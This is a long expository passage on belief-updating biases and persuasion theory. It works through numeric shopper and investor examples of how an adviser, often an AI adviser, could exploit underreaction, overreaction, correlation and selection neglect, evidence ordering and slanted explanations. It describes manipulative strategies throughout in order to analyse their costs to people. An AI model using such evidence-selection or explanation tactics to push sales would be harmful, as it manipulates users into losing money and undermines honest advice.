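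Ba and colleagues tested this with 3,856 online participants and between two and eleven bags. With two bags, people underreacted on average. With three, most overreacted at every signal accuracy tried, and overreaction was greatest with eleven. The proposed explanation is that a red ball draws attention to the reddest bag, so people give that bag too much weight, while imprecise calculation pulls their answers back towards an even split. On this account, imprecision has the larger effect when there are two bags, and attention has the larger effect when there are more. Imprecision alone captured essentially all the predictable variation in simple tasks but only 36% in complex ones, where the two together captured 92%.

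When a version of the task steered attention to bags more or less at random, people underreacted again, so complexity doesn't produce overreaction by itself. *The Role of Representational and Computational Complexity in Belief Formation* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2025) reports that when nothing stands out, more complex environments lead to more underreaction.

Prior beliefs can also affect whether people underreact or overreact. When participants knew that one of two bags had a 70% chance of being chosen, they underreacted to a ball that pointed to that bag and overreacted to one that pointed to the other. The question asked matters too. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information and found that they underreacted when judging the hidden state but overreacted when predicting future outcomes. (They were predicting events, not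 their own later beliefs, so this doesn't measure forecast bias in the sense used here.) One test is therefore not enough to classify someone as an overreactor.

### One experiment that measured both

Most of this research measures nothing beyond people's posterior beliefs, meaning what they believe after seeing the evidence. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann's experiment in Munich, where participants were learning how much tedious work they would do, is an exception.

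The experiment took 187 people through five sessions over three weeks. On two work dates, about a week apart, they could complete up to 40 screens of a dull task such as dragging sliders to set positions. Pay per screen fell as they went on, and completing 20 or more screens counted as high effort. Before the first work date, each person gave probabilities for all four combinations of high and low effort on the two dates. After the first date, each gave a new probability of high effort on the second. A person's effort on the first date was therefore the signal, and her effort on the second was the state. The main analysis used 168 people, leaving out those the experiment had held to an amount of work chosen in advance.

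Nobody had told the participants how informative the signal was, so the researchers worked it out from behaviour. People who made a high effort on the second date were 3.57 times as likely as the others to have made one on the first. The average prior for high effort on the second date was 61.4%. By Bayes' rule, the probability should rise to 85.0% after high effort on the first date, and participants reported 83.6%. After low effort it should fall to 16.9%, and they reported 19.2%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Any average interpretation bias was therefore small, though this doesn't prove that there was none. Participants were still too optimistic at the end because they had started out too optimistic. They expected high effort 53.7% of the time, and it happened 43.5% of the time.

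The forecasts were worse. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann used each person's four probabilities to calculate the belief she should have expected to reach. Someone who puts 50% on working hard both times, and 10% on working hard only the first time, should expect that after working hard on the first date she will be 50/60, or 83%, sure of working hard on the second. The averages below leave out 16 people who had given zero probability to what they then did.

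| | After low effort | After high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the first work date | 37.3% | 79.4% |
| Belief their own probabilities implied they would reach | 29.6% | 80.6% |
| Belief they reported | 17.8% | 83.8% |
| Share who then worked hard | 7.4% | 75.3% |

People who slacked on the first date had implicitly expected slacking to lower their confidence by about 8 points, but it fell by nearly 20. Overall, people's predictions improved eight times as much as their own probabilities had implied. The result was the same when people did a different task on the second date, counting zeroes in tables of digits.

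Paying people for predictions about their own effort could have led them to work to fit the prediction, so the experiment paid for only a randomly chosen half of the predictions. The participants who were paid for theirs worked no harder than the rest. One remaining limitation is that nobody asked participants directly what they expected to believe. The calculation assumes they expected to apply Bayes' rule to their own probabilities, which would be wrong for anyone who foresaw misreading the evidence. These participants also expected to learn too little, whereas the shopper who paid for a useless research report expected to learn too much. One experiment about effort is weak evidence of what people expect from an adviser.

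### Misjudging the sender

In all these experiments the evidence comes from chance, a game or the person's own behaviour. An adviser chooses what to reveal, so people can also misjudge how that choice was made. In *The Errors behind Being Persuaded*, Guan ran persuasion games and elicited beliefs at different stages to separate errors in strategic reasoning about the sender's disclosure policy from errors in probabilistic reasoning about the signal. The two kinds of error were similar in size, largely unrelated to each other and stable across settings.

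These two errors don't correspond one-to-one with forecast bias and interpretation bias. In the earlier example, the adviser recommends every good product and 22.2% of the bad ones, so a recommendation should leave the shopper 60% sure that the product is good. If she thinks it recommends only 10% of the bad ones, she is making a strategic error. She applies Bayes' rule correctly to the wrong policy and ends up 76.9% sure, which is an interpretation bias. She also expects a recommendation for 32.5% of products when the true figure is 41.7%, which is a forecast bias. Because one strategic error can produce both biases, Guan's finding that the two errors are largely unrelated doesn't show whether the two biases are also unrelated.

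### Inferring a bias from what someone buys

All the methods described so far rely on people stating probabilities, which customers rarely do. *Bias Detection via Signaling* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows how to learn about a bias from choices alone. The paper assumes linear underreaction, meaning that a person's updated belief is a weighted average of her prior and the Bayesian posterior. The unknown is the weight on the prior, which is zero for a Bayesian and one for someone who never updates.

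To measure a person's weight on the prior, the tester chooses evidence that would leave someone with a particular weight indifferent. The shopper starts with a 25% prior that a product is good and buys if her belief reaches 60%. To test whether her weight on the prior is above or below one half, the tester needs a recommendation whose correct posterior is 95%, because 60% is halfway between 25% and 95%. Recommending all good products and about 1.8% of bad ones produces that posterior. If she buys a recommended product, her weight is at most one half, and if she declines, it is at least one half. About 26% of products get a recommendation, so the tester needs 3.8 products on average to get an answer.

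A second test narrows the range. A shopper who gives her prior a weight of one quarter buys only if the correct posterior is at least 71.7%. If a shopper bought at 95% but declines at 71.7%, her weight is between a quarter and a half. Each further test can halve the interval again. The tests can't distinguish between weights above about 53%, because even proof that the product is good would leave such a shopper's belief below 60%, and she would never buy.

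This is a theoretical result, and Chen and colleagues did not test it on people. The tester has to know the shopper's prior, what she gains from each choice and whether each product is in fact good, and the shopper has to know the disclosure policy. Most importantly, one choice is conclusive only if underreaction is the only possible explanation for it. A shopper who reads the evidence correctly but dislikes risk might also decline at 71.7%, and the tester would wrongly conclude that she is biased. The method also doesn't cover overreaction. Still, it takes very few observations, and a seller could use it as easily as a researcher could.

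### Where the measurements mislead

The answer in the Grether example had two possible explanations, and there are often more than two. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026), in *Belief Bias Identification*, removes some of this ambiguity by asking people for a whole distribution of beliefs instead of a single number. Suppose someone estimates the share of red balls in an urn. Her prior is a beta distribution, a standard choice for unknown proportions, with both parameters equal to 9, so it is centred on one half. She then sees eight red balls and two blue. Bayes' rule adds the red count to the first parameter and the blue count to the second, which makes her best estimate 17/28, or 61%.

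One person counts every ball twice and ends with parameters of 25 and 13. Another counts the balls correctly but underweights the prior, and ends with 12.5 and 6.5. Both give 66% as their best estimate, so a researcher who asked only for that number couldn't tell which mistake each had made. The researcher could tell by also asking how sure they are, because the first person is much surer, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points against 10.6.

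Gonzalez-Fernandez applied this approach in a laboratory experiment with 99 urns. When the model allowed for only two biases, participants as a group appeared to overreact to signals and neglect base rates. When it also allowed for optimism, confirmation bias and reactions to streaks, the group's overreaction disappeared, but base-rate neglect remained. Individual results differed considerably from the average. The most common bias among individuals was the hot-hand fallacy, here meaning reading too much into a run of the same colour, but it hardly showed in the group results because people's errors partly cancelled out.

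Random errors can also look like bias. If the correct answer is 97%, a careless participant has far more room to err downwards than upwards, so the average will look like underreaction. Excluding answers can also distort the average. Ba and colleagues left out answers that moved in the wrong direction, a rule they had registered in advance. If the correct movement is 4 points and answers are spread evenly between −6 and 14, the average is correct, but dropping the negative answers raises it to 7. This distortion is largest when the correct movement is small, which is also where overreaction tended to be strongest, so part of the measured overreaction could come from the exclusion.

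The largest difference between a bag experiment and a conversation with an AI adviser is that participants in the experiment know the prior and how accurate the signal is. Someone talking to an adviser knows neither, and an outside observer may not know them either. The Munich experiment dealt with this by waiting for outcomes and using them to work out how informative the signal had been. An auditor could do the same with an adviser's recommendations if somebody records how the products turned out. Comparing movement with uncertainty doesn't require outcomes, but people have to keep stating their beliefs during the conversation. Augenblick and colleagues' account of weak and strong signals also assumes that people notice the evidence and can tell which way it points. People may do neither when an answer is long and friendly and mixes praise with caveats.

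## Choosing evidence for someone who misreads it

When the shopper read evidence correctly, the adviser could sell her at most 41.7% of products, and on average she neither gained nor lost. Now suppose she has an interpretation bias, and the adviser knows how she will read each piece of evidence. It still can't change the price or show her anything false, so it can only choose which true evidence she sees.

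### Planning around a distorted belief

De Clippel and Zhang showed that Kamenica and Gentzkow's method still works for a large class of biased readers. Each message now goes with two beliefs: the correct posterior, which the adviser controls through its disclosure policy, and the belief the shopper reaches. For updating rules in this class, her belief depends only on her prior and the correct posterior, so the adviser can work out what she would do at each correct posterior and plot its own payoff against that posterior. The rest of the method is the same, and the correct posteriors still have to average to the prior, however badly she reads the messages.

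An updating rule belongs to the class if she reaches the same belief after any two messages with the same likelihood ratio, regardless of their wording or what else the adviser might have sent. Linear and geometric underreaction, base-rate neglect, partisan bias and cognitive noise all qualify, as does correct updating from a different prior. Rabin and Schrag's confirmation bias doesn't, because the same signal can lead to different beliefs. Double-counting repeated reports doesn't qualify either, because her belief then depends on how the adviser splits up the evidence.

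With some biases, the adviser needs no evidence to persuade the shopper. Under partisan bias on the posterior, her belief is the correct posterior raised to the power α. If α is 1/3, an uninformative message moves her belief from 25% to 63%. She then buys every product, good or bad, and loses 35 dollars on average.

### What overreaction costs the shopper

Geometric updating is a less extreme case. Her posterior odds are her prior odds times L^α, where L is the likelihood ratio of the message. She overreacts if α is 1.5 and underreacts if α is 0.7.

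Her prior odds are 1/3, and she buys at 60%, or odds of 1.5. She therefore buys when L^α is at least 4.5, which means L is at least 4.5^(1/α). For the overreactor, this threshold is 2.73. Multiplying it by the prior odds gives correct odds of 0.909, so she buys when the true probability of a good product is only 47.6%. For the underreactor, the threshold is 8.57, which gives correct odds of 2.86 and a true probability of 74.1%.

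The adviser's best policy has the same form as before, so the share of products a buyer purchases is 0.25 divided by the true probability at which she buys. The overreactor pays 60 dollars for products worth 47.60 dollars on average, so she loses an average of 12.40 dollars per purchase. She buys 52.5% of products, so her average loss is 6.51 dollars per product considered. The underreactor gains an average of 14.08 dollars per purchase and buys 33.7% of products, so her average gain is 4.75 dollars per product considered.

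| | Underreaction (α = 0.7) | No bias (α = 1) | Overreaction (α = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability at which she buys | 74.1% | 60% | 47.6% |
| Share of bad products recommended | 11.7% | 22.2% | 36.7% |
| Products sold | 33.7% | 41.7% | 52.5% |
| Shopper's average gain | 4.75 dollars | 0 | −6.51 dollars |

The overreactor's loss counts as exploitation in the strict sense. If the adviser had ignored her bias and used the policy for an unbiased shopper, it would have sold her 41.7% of products and she would have broken even. By adapting to her bias, it sells more and she loses money. Adapting to the underreactor benefits both sides. Under the policy for an unbiased shopper, she would be only 49% sure after a recommendation, so she would never buy. The adviser has to give her better evidence to sell her anything.

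Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026) use the same prior and cutoff with linear underreaction in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*. They suggest that people may underweight advice because it comes from an algorithm. If the shopper gives the correct posterior a weight of 0.7 and her prior a weight of 0.3, she buys once the true probability reaches 75%. The adviser sells a third of products, and she gains 5 dollars on average. As her weight on the evidence falls towards 0.467, her gain rises to the full 10 dollars, because the adviser has to reveal more. Below 0.467, she never buys and gains nothing. De Clippel and Zhang found the same pattern for a customer biased against a product, where a moderate bias helps her but a strong one prevents any sale.

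An adviser that cares only about sales would always prefer a shopper whose updating is closer to correct over one who underreacts linearly, but other advisers might not. In an example from de Clippel and Zhang, a manager must decide whether to pursue a venture, and Abe gathers the evidence. Abe wants to run the venture if it is good. But if the manager becomes more than 80% sure that it is good, she will give the job to Bob, who makes both gains and losses bigger. Abe therefore has to hold back evidence to keep her at 80%. If she underreacts slightly, he can reveal more without losing the job, and his expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.30. De Clippel and Zhang prove that when the adviser's payoff can depend on the truth in any way, almost no two updating rules in their class are ranked the same way by every adviser.

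### How much the adviser has to know

These calculations give the adviser the shopper's exact α. If it treats an unbiased shopper as an overreactor, its recommendation leaves her at 47.6% and it sells nothing. Suppose it has to use one policy for a mixed crowd of overreactors and unbiased shoppers. The policy for overreactors sells 52.5% of products, but only to them, while the unbiased policy sells 41.7% to everyone. Adapting pays only if at least 79% of the crowd overreact. An adviser that can tailor its policy to each person doesn't face this trade-off, provided it can tell people apart. (Pan and colleagues' paper is mainly about how an adviser could learn a bias from someone's choices.)

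The adviser's uncertainty about small errors can also protect people. Suppose it thinks a shopper's belief may be up to five percentage points below the correct one, and it wants to be sure of the sale. It then has to aim for a correct belief of 65%, which lowers its sales rate to 38.5%. An unbiased shopper would gain $1.92 on average instead of nothing.

The shopper may also have information from sources that the adviser can't see or control. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) gives an algorithm that lets an adviser learn to persuade such people over many rounds, but outside evidence still limits what the adviser can do in any one case. If a recommendation leaves the unbiased shopper at exactly 60% and she then reads one critical review elsewhere, she drops to 27% and the recommendation fails.

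### Losses without limit

So far the offer has been fixed, and the adviser has chosen the evidence. *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) studies an adversary who chooses the offer but not the evidence. A person privately sees a signal, and then the adversary, who wants her to lose as much as possible, offers her a choice of bets, which she can decline. He knows how she reads signals but not which one she saw. He can make her expected loss as large as he likes if she overreacts, but he can't make her lose on average if she only ever underreacts.

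The first result needs only one bet. After the shopper reads a review, the correct probability that the product is good is 57.1% if the review is praise and 7.7% if it is criticism. An overreactor with α = 1.5 instead reaches 72.7% and 4.0%. Suppose she is offered a bet that wins 35 dollars if the product is good and loses 65 if it is bad, which breaks even at 65%. Someone who reads the evidence correctly would refuse it after either review. The overreactor takes it after praise, expecting to gain 7.70 dollars, but she loses 7.86 on average. Praise comes 35% of the time, so offering her the bet after every review costs her an average of 2.75 dollars per review. If the stakes were a thousand times larger, she would make the same choices and lose an average of 2,750 dollars.

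The argument for underreaction is less obvious. With α = 0.5, her belief that the product is good is 40.0% after praise and 14.3% after criticism. A bet that wins 90 dollars if the product is good and loses 10 if it is bad breaks even at 10%, so she wrongly takes it after criticism and loses 2.31 dollars on average. But her belief lies between her prior and the correct posterior, so any bet that looks good at her belief and is bad at the correct posterior must also be good at her prior. She also takes this bet after praise, when it is worth 47.14 dollars, and gains 15 dollars on average overall. The gain always outweighs the loss because the correct posteriors average to the prior. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer extend the proof from one bet to any number by adding them one at a time.

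An underreactor can still miss out on gains. Whitmeyer's *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) describes the underreactor's typical mistake as a false negative, where she fails to act even though the evidence justified it. "Cannot lose" means only that she does no worse than if she declined everything.

The "unlimited" result requires stakes that can grow. The model measures payoffs in utility, but people have limited savings and usually dislike risk, so a shopper who accepts the 65-dollar bet may well refuse the 65,000-dollar one. An adviser with many users could instead take a small amount from each, which could add up to a large total without ruining anyone.

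This result depends less on knowing the person's updating rule than the earlier calculation did, where a wrong guess about the shopper's α lost the adviser the sale. Anyone who reads the praise correctly declines the bet that breaks even at 65% and loses nothing, so only people who misread it accept. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer show that such a bet works if the person has some chance of reaching a belief well outside the range of correct ones. With more than two signals, though, someone can overreact to a mild signal and still hold a belief within the correct range, and then this simple bet doesn't work.

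The guarantee for underreactors assumes that whoever makes the offer doesn't know which signal the person saw. An AI adviser that supplied the evidence does know. It could offer the 10% bet only after criticism, when the underreactor loses $2.31 each time. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer point out that the bookmaker in the classic argument for Bayesian updating can also choose bets based on the signal, and can profit from anyone who departs from Bayes' rule. Underreaction therefore protects a shopper facing a fixed price much better than one whose adviser can tailor offers to what it has just told her.

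### Releasing evidence in steps

An adviser can also choose when to release evidence. The timing makes no difference to a correct updater, who ends up with the same belief whether she gets two reports together or a week apart. It makes no difference under geometric updating either, because L₁^α × L₂^α equals (L₁L₂)^α. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025) proves this for a wider family of rules that give the same result whether applied in one step or two.

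Base-rate neglect is different, because each new message makes the person discount everything she believed before it. For example, a shopper who raises her prior odds to the power 1/2 buys at a true probability of 46.4% after a single message, and the adviser sells 53.9% of products. If the adviser first sends something irrelevant, she treats it as news and discounts her prior, so her belief rises from 25% to 36.6%. She discounts again when the recommendation arrives, and buys at a true probability of 39.7%. Sales rise to 63.0%, and her average loss rises from 7.32 dollars to 12.80. In the prosecutor's version of the problem, Kobayashi proves that two steps always help the prosecutor against base-rate neglect. If the judge instead gives her prior too much weight, two steps hurt the prosecutor, who should release everything at once.

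When someone underreacts linearly to evidence, an adviser can help by repeating it over time. A shopper who is 25% sure that a product is good, and who gives that prior a weight of 60%, becomes only 55% sure after seeing proof, so she doesn't buy. If 55% becomes her new prior and the adviser repeats the proof, she reaches 73% and buys, which benefits them both. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that repetition helps in this way whenever the two share aims and one message wouldn't give her the full benefit of the truth.

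The same technique works for an adviser with other aims. In one of their examples, the adviser wants the person's belief to be as high as possible. The person starts at 50% and gives her prior half the weight in each update. The adviser reveals the truth once, and repeats it only if it is favourable. Her belief is equally likely to end at 25% or 87.5%, an average of 56.25%. With a single message, no policy could have moved the average from 50%.

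Pacing can also lead the shopper to buy products that the evidence has already shown to be bad. Suppose she gives her prior a weight of 20%. The best single message sells 36.4% of products and gains her $3.18. Every product the adviser doesn't recommend is bad, but she still gives each a 5% chance of being good. The adviser then offers a second opinion on these products, using a test that favours all good products and 1.9% of bad ones. Since only bad products are left, every favourable second opinion is about a bad product. She takes it as strong evidence, raises her belief that the product is good to 60%, and buys. Sales rise by 1.2 percentage points and her gain drops to $2.47. She underreacted at each step, but her final belief is far too high, so von Beringe and Whitmeyer's guarantee no longer applies to her.

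In Kobayashi's example, two steps hurt the adviser under linear underreaction. This is consistent with Azrieli and Das's result, because Kobayashi fixes the first step in advance as a halfway version of the best single message, while Azrieli and Das let the adviser choose every step and stop when it likes. The results also depend on how the bias works over time. If the person combines all the evidence correctly and underreacts only once, at the end, the adviser gains nothing from pacing. If each step pulls her back towards her original prior, the adviser often gains less. Neither paper tests these possibilities on people, although Azrieli and Das cite an experiment by Hoffman, Kagel and Levin in which people's beliefs depended on the order of the signals.

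### When early evidence sticks

When someone has confirmation bias, the order in which they see evidence can permanently determine what they believe. In Rabin and Schrag's model (*First Impressions Matter*, 1999), even an infinite amount of information may not correct a false belief.

Suppose a product is bad, so 80% of its reviews are critical, and a shopper starts out thinking it equally likely to be good or bad. She misreads half of the reviews that contradict her current view as supporting it. Once she leans towards "good", 60% of the reviews look favourable to her (the 20% that are, plus half of the 80% that aren't), so the more she reads, the surer she becomes that the product is good. This happens whenever she misreads more than 37.5% of contrary reviews. Below that, she eventually concludes that the product is bad. Bohren and Hauser prove that a cutoff of this kind also exists when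 the rate and size of the misreading vary with the person's belief.

If the reviews arrive in random order, she has about a 9% chance of becoming permanently convinced that the bad product is good. If the adviser shows her three favourable reviews first and then lets the rest through in random order, the chance rises to 73%, even though the adviser hasn't hidden or invented anything. The calculation assumes that she doesn't suspect the order and never finds out how the product performs. The second assumption is more realistic for a pension than for a kettle, because a buyer may not find out for decades how well a pension performs.

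In an experiment on financial advice, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues also found that first impressions and confirmation bias had a large effect on what clients would pay advisers. Almost two thirds of participants made choices that fit a model of learning with limited memory. The experiment concerned clients' opinions of an adviser rather than of a product, but an AI adviser could also benefit from a good first impression.

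Misreading doesn't always help the adviser. *Misinterpreted Persuasion* (Sun, 2024) studies a person who sometimes mistakes one message for another. She can lose if she doesn't know she does this, but if she knows and allows for it, only the adviser can lose. Suppose the shopper mistakes 10% of the adviser's "don't buy" messages for recommendations. If she is unaware of this, the adviser sells 47.5% of products and she loses 3.50 dollars on average. If she is aware of it, the adviser has to recommend fewer bad products, sales return to 41.7% and she breaks even. With confirmation bias, the result also depends on which way she leans. A shopper who starts out thinking a product has a 25% chance of being good tends to mistake recommendations for warnings, which reduces the adviser's sales. One who starts at 55% leans towards "good" but isn't yet ready to buy, and the adviser gains at her expense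 if she is unaware of her bias.

### Repeated reports and missing ones

Someone can read each piece of evidence correctly and still be mistaken about where it came from. One such error is correlation neglect, or treating reports that share a source as independent. If an adviser shows the shopper one favourable review in two places and she counts it twice, she ends up 84% confident when she should be 57% confident.

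With identical copies, correlation neglect works like geometric overreaction with α equal to the number of copies, so the adviser can choose how strongly she overreacts. With two copies of its recommendation, it can sell 60.4% of products. With five, it can sell 80.5%, which loses her $23.31 on average. With enough copies, it can sell almost everything. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin prove more generally that a sender can get as close as it likes to its ideal outcome by sending enough signals to someone with correlation neglect.

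Real people seem to neglect correlation only partly. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) had participants form estimates from several reports, which overlapped for one group of 47 and were independent for another group of 47. On a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it, the median was 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 with independent ones. When higher stakes nearly doubled average earnings, the median for overlapping reports was still 0.65, but it fell to 0.00 when the researchers made the task simpler. Participants differed a lot, but the typical one could correct for repetition and did so only partly when the problem was complicated. That is some cause for concern about AI advisers, since an adviser can decide how complicated to make an answer.

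The other error is selection neglect, or ignoring what the source left out. Suppose each product has ten genuine, independent reviews, and the adviser shows the shopper two favourable ones whenever it can find two. Nearly every good product has two, but so do 62% of bad ones. After seeing two favourable reviews, the correct probability that the product is good is therefore 35%. A shopper who treats them as two randomly chosen reviews reaches 84% and buys. The adviser sells 72% of products, and she loses about 18 dollars on average.

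In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2017) tested this error in experiments where participants estimated an average from a sample that systematically left things out. Some corrected fully for the missing information, but many others averaged what they could see, as if nothing were missing. Enke designed the experiments with news sources in mind, since these often choose what to share based on what their audience already believes. The participants faced a numerical task rather than a persuasive adviser, so the results show that the error is common but not how much an adviser could gain from it.

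### Whether an adviser can commit

Kamenica and Gentzkow, de Clippel and Zhang, and Pan and colleagues all assume that the adviser commits to a disclosure policy and that the person knows the policy. An obvious objection is that real advisers can't commit.

This objection has less force against AI. A developer trains and configures an AI system before it talks to most of its users, and the same system then answers millions of people. It will tend to make the same recommendation each time a given situation comes up. That tendency is a disclosure policy in the theoretical model's sense, even if nobody wrote it down. The system can't privately abandon the policy in one conversation, because any tendency to make exceptions is already part of it. The policy stays fixed only until developers update the system or change its instructions.

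The other half of the assumption is harder to defend, because users rarely know the policy. Suspicious users may ignore the advice, but a trusting user may buy more than she would if she knew the policy. The shopper who thought the adviser recommended only 10% of bad products was 76.9% sure that a recommended product was good. If the adviser actually recommends half of the bad products, the chance is only 40%, the adviser sells 62.5% of products, and she loses $12.50 on average. An adviser with a secret policy can therefore sell more than the 41.7% of products calculated for the unbiased shopper and the 52.5% for the overreactor.

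Correlation neglect and selection neglect don't depend on commitment. The shopper who saw two favourable reviews out of ten could have checked that both were real and still gone wrong, because she didn't ask how the adviser had picked them.

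## Supplying the explanation along with the evidence

An adviser can also leave the evidence unchanged and tell the shopper how to interpret it. This shapes her updating rule directly instead of working around the one she already has. A conversational AI does this when someone asks what a set of reviews, a test result or a price chart means. The answer may be honest and useful, since few people can interpret a medical test without help. But evidence usually has several possible explanations, and an adviser with its own aims can pick the one that leads to a sale.

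### A strategy change found in hindsight

In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) assume that a person has an explanation of her own and hears another from the adviser. An explanation here is an account of how likely the evidence would be in each state of the world. She doesn't invent new explanations. She adopts whichever of the two makes the evidence she has seen more probable given her prior, and then applies Bayes' rule.

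Suppose an investment fund did worse than the market for two years and then better for three. An investor assumes that the fund has the same chance of beating the market every year, and before seeing the record she considers every value of that chance equally likely. The adviser, who earns a commission, suggests that the fund changed its strategy at some point, so only the later years matter. It can choose among four dates:

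| Explanation | Probability of this record | Chance of beating the market next year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.7% | 57% |
| Change after year 1 | 2.5% | 67% |
| Change after year 2 | 8.3% | 80% |
| Change after year 3 | 2.8% | 75% |
| Change after year 4 | 1.7% | 67% |

After k good years out of n, her estimate for the next year is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The probability of that exact run of years is k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and if the strategy changed, she multiplies the probabilities of the two runs. A change after year 2 makes the record five times as probable as no change does, so she adopts that explanation and becomes 80% confident. (The 57% and 80% come from Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example of an entrepreneur with two failed startups followed by three successful ones.)

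The fund may never have changed anything. The adviser chose the date after seeing the record. If the fund has an even chance every year, 14 of the 32 possible five-year records contain a date that both fits better than "no change" and raises the investor's estimate. She should treat the adviser's date as the best of four attempts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people don't make this adjustment, and point out that even social scientists have trouble appreciating the dangers of searching data for patterns.

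A real-world example is the business book *Good to Great*. Its author picked 11 companies because their shares had done exceptionally well for 15 years, then looked for what they had in common. When the book came out, the explanation that these companies had made a leap fitted their share returns eight times as well as the explanation that nothing had changed. With nearly 20 more years of data, it fitted 25% worse than the no-change explanation.

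### How far an explanation can move a belief

An adviser's explanation has to fit the evidence better than the person's own, which limits what the adviser can get them to believe. Let p be the shopper's prior that a product is good, and F the probability that her own explanation gives to the evidence. If she adopts the adviser's explanation, her posterior by Bayes' rule is P(evidence | good) × p / P(evidence). P(evidence | good) can't exceed 1, and P(evidence) must be at least F, or she would keep her own explanation. Her posterior therefore can't exceed p/F.

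The shopper who reads reviews correctly expects praise 35% of the time, and she rejects the adviser's explanation if her own fits the review better. After praise, the adviser can therefore make her at most 25/35, or 71%, sure that the gadget is good. It does this by telling her that every good gadget gets praise and only 13% of bad ones do. She should be 57% sure, and she buys at 60%, so the explanation leads her to buy at an average loss of $2.86. The adviser can't convince her that praise *proves* a gadget is good, because praise would then come only 25% of the time, and her own explanation would fit better. After criticism, which she expects 65% of the time, the adviser can't make her more than 38% sure that the gadget is good.

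More evidence can weaken this protection. Suppose she reads five critical reviews followed by five favourable ones. They cancel out, so her belief should stay at 25%. But her own explanation gives that exact sequence a probability of about one in 9,500, which makes p/F far greater than 1 and removes the limit. The adviser might say that every early buyer complained about a fault, and that the manufacturer then fixed it. This explanation fits hundreds of times better and leaves her more than 99% sure the product is good. Evidence that she'll interpret in only one way does protect her. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that enough of it defeats any misleading explanation, whereas enough ambiguous evidence lets the adviser induce any belief that the clear evidence hasn't ruled out. The second result assumes that she will consider any explanation, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

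Talking to people privately also helps the adviser. In another of their examples, one investor is 20% sure that a fund is good and another is 40% sure, and each will invest once he is 50% sure. After a year of high returns, a broker can persuade each of them separately, but no single explanation persuades both. The more optimistic investor already considers high returns common, so he accepts only a modest claim about what they show, and that claim raises the other investor's confidence to only 38%. An AI assistant that talks to people one at a time can give each a different explanation. It still has to find explanations that work, and *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats the computation needed to produce persuasive messages as an important limit on persuasion. An AI could probably search through more explanations than a human salesperson could.

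Not every explanation that raises sales is harmful. In their *Online Appendix*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam split the effect on the person into two parts. The first is what she would gain by replacing her own explanation with the true one, and the second is what she gains or loses because the adviser's explanation differs from the true one. The shopper already had the true explanation, so the first part is zero and her whole $2.86 loss comes from the second. A patient who had no idea how to read a test result might still benefit from a slanted explanation, though an honest one would have helped her more.

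### Explanations offered before the evidence

Sometimes the adviser has to speak before the evidence arrives, or without knowing what the person has already seen. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) shows that the adviser can then offer several explanations and let the person adopt whichever best fits the evidence. In the paper's example, an investor is 70% sure that the market will rise. She knows whether its past performance was good or bad, but her financial adviser doesn't. He gives her two explanations. The first is that good performance always comes before a rise and bad performance before a fall, and the second is the reverse. If she has seen good performance, she adopts the first explanation, because good performance had a 70% chance under it and only a 30% chance under the second. She then becomes certain of a rise. If she has seen bad performance, she adopts the second and is again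 certain of a rise. The same two explanations would make an investor who starts at 30% certain of a fall, so the adviser has to know which outcome the investor already thinks is more likely.

Someone who updates correctly can never expect to become more confident whatever she sees. Aina derives a looser limit for a shopper who has no explanation of her own for reviews. If an explanation gives praise a probability of 40%, it gives criticism 60%, so after criticism she will switch to another explanation only if that one gives criticism at least 60%. In general, the probability of praise under the explanation she adopts after praise, plus the probability of criticism under the one she adopts after criticism, must be at least one. An explanation that raises her belief from p to x can give the evidence a probability of at most p/x. If her prior is 25%, the adviser can therefore bring her to 50%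 after either kind of review, but not to 60% after both.

If reviews can be good, mixed or bad, the adviser can offer three explanations, and three times 25/60 is more than one. She then buys after any review and loses 35 dollars on average. But if she already has the correct explanation, Aina shows that the limit of p/F applies again to each signal, and the adviser gains nothing by offering explanations in advance instead of offering one afterwards.

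The timing of an explanation determines which bias it can affect. An explanation that comes after the evidence can change only how the person interprets that evidence, while an earlier one can also change her forecast and so lead her to overpay for information.

Offering several explanations can also make the investor's forecast of her own beliefs incompatible with how she updates them. Under either of the adviser's explanations, she should expect a 70% chance of becoming certain of a rise and a 30% chance of becoming certain of a fall, but she always becomes certain of a rise. Her forecast would average to her prior while her actual posteriors would not, so no single misspecified model could account for both. Aina doesn't study forecasts, and nobody has tested whether people in this position forecast this way.

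### A partial key to the adviser's own messages

*Strategic Interpretations* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen, 2019) considers an adviser who sends messages that need explaining and also supplies the explanation. Everything in the explanation must be accurate, but the adviser can leave things out.

Suppose each product comes with a report on five checks. Good products pass all five, and bad ones pass just one, chosen at random. For every product, the adviser explains one check that it passed, and truthfully says that all good products pass that check but only one in five bad ones does. This raises the shopper's estimate that the product is good from 25% to 62.5%, so she buys it. Since every product passes at least one check, she buys them all and again loses 35 dollars on average. If she had understood the whole report, she would have seen that four failed checks mean a bad product. Her mistake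 resembles selection neglect, except that the report contains the information she is missing, but she can't understand it.

The adviser gains more from longer messages. In the original example, a customer accepts an offer if she is at least 50% sure it is good. With two-part messages, the adviser can get her to accept every time if her prior is at least one third. With ten-part messages and a key that explains five parts at a time, a prior of 0.4% is enough. The adviser doesn't need to commit to a policy, because it has no reason to deviate from one that always succeeds.

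Some customers might instead get a complete key from someone on their side. With two-part messages, the adviser does best to stop misleading the others once half of its customers have such a key. With ten-part messages, that threshold rises to 99.6%.

### How people weigh rival explanations

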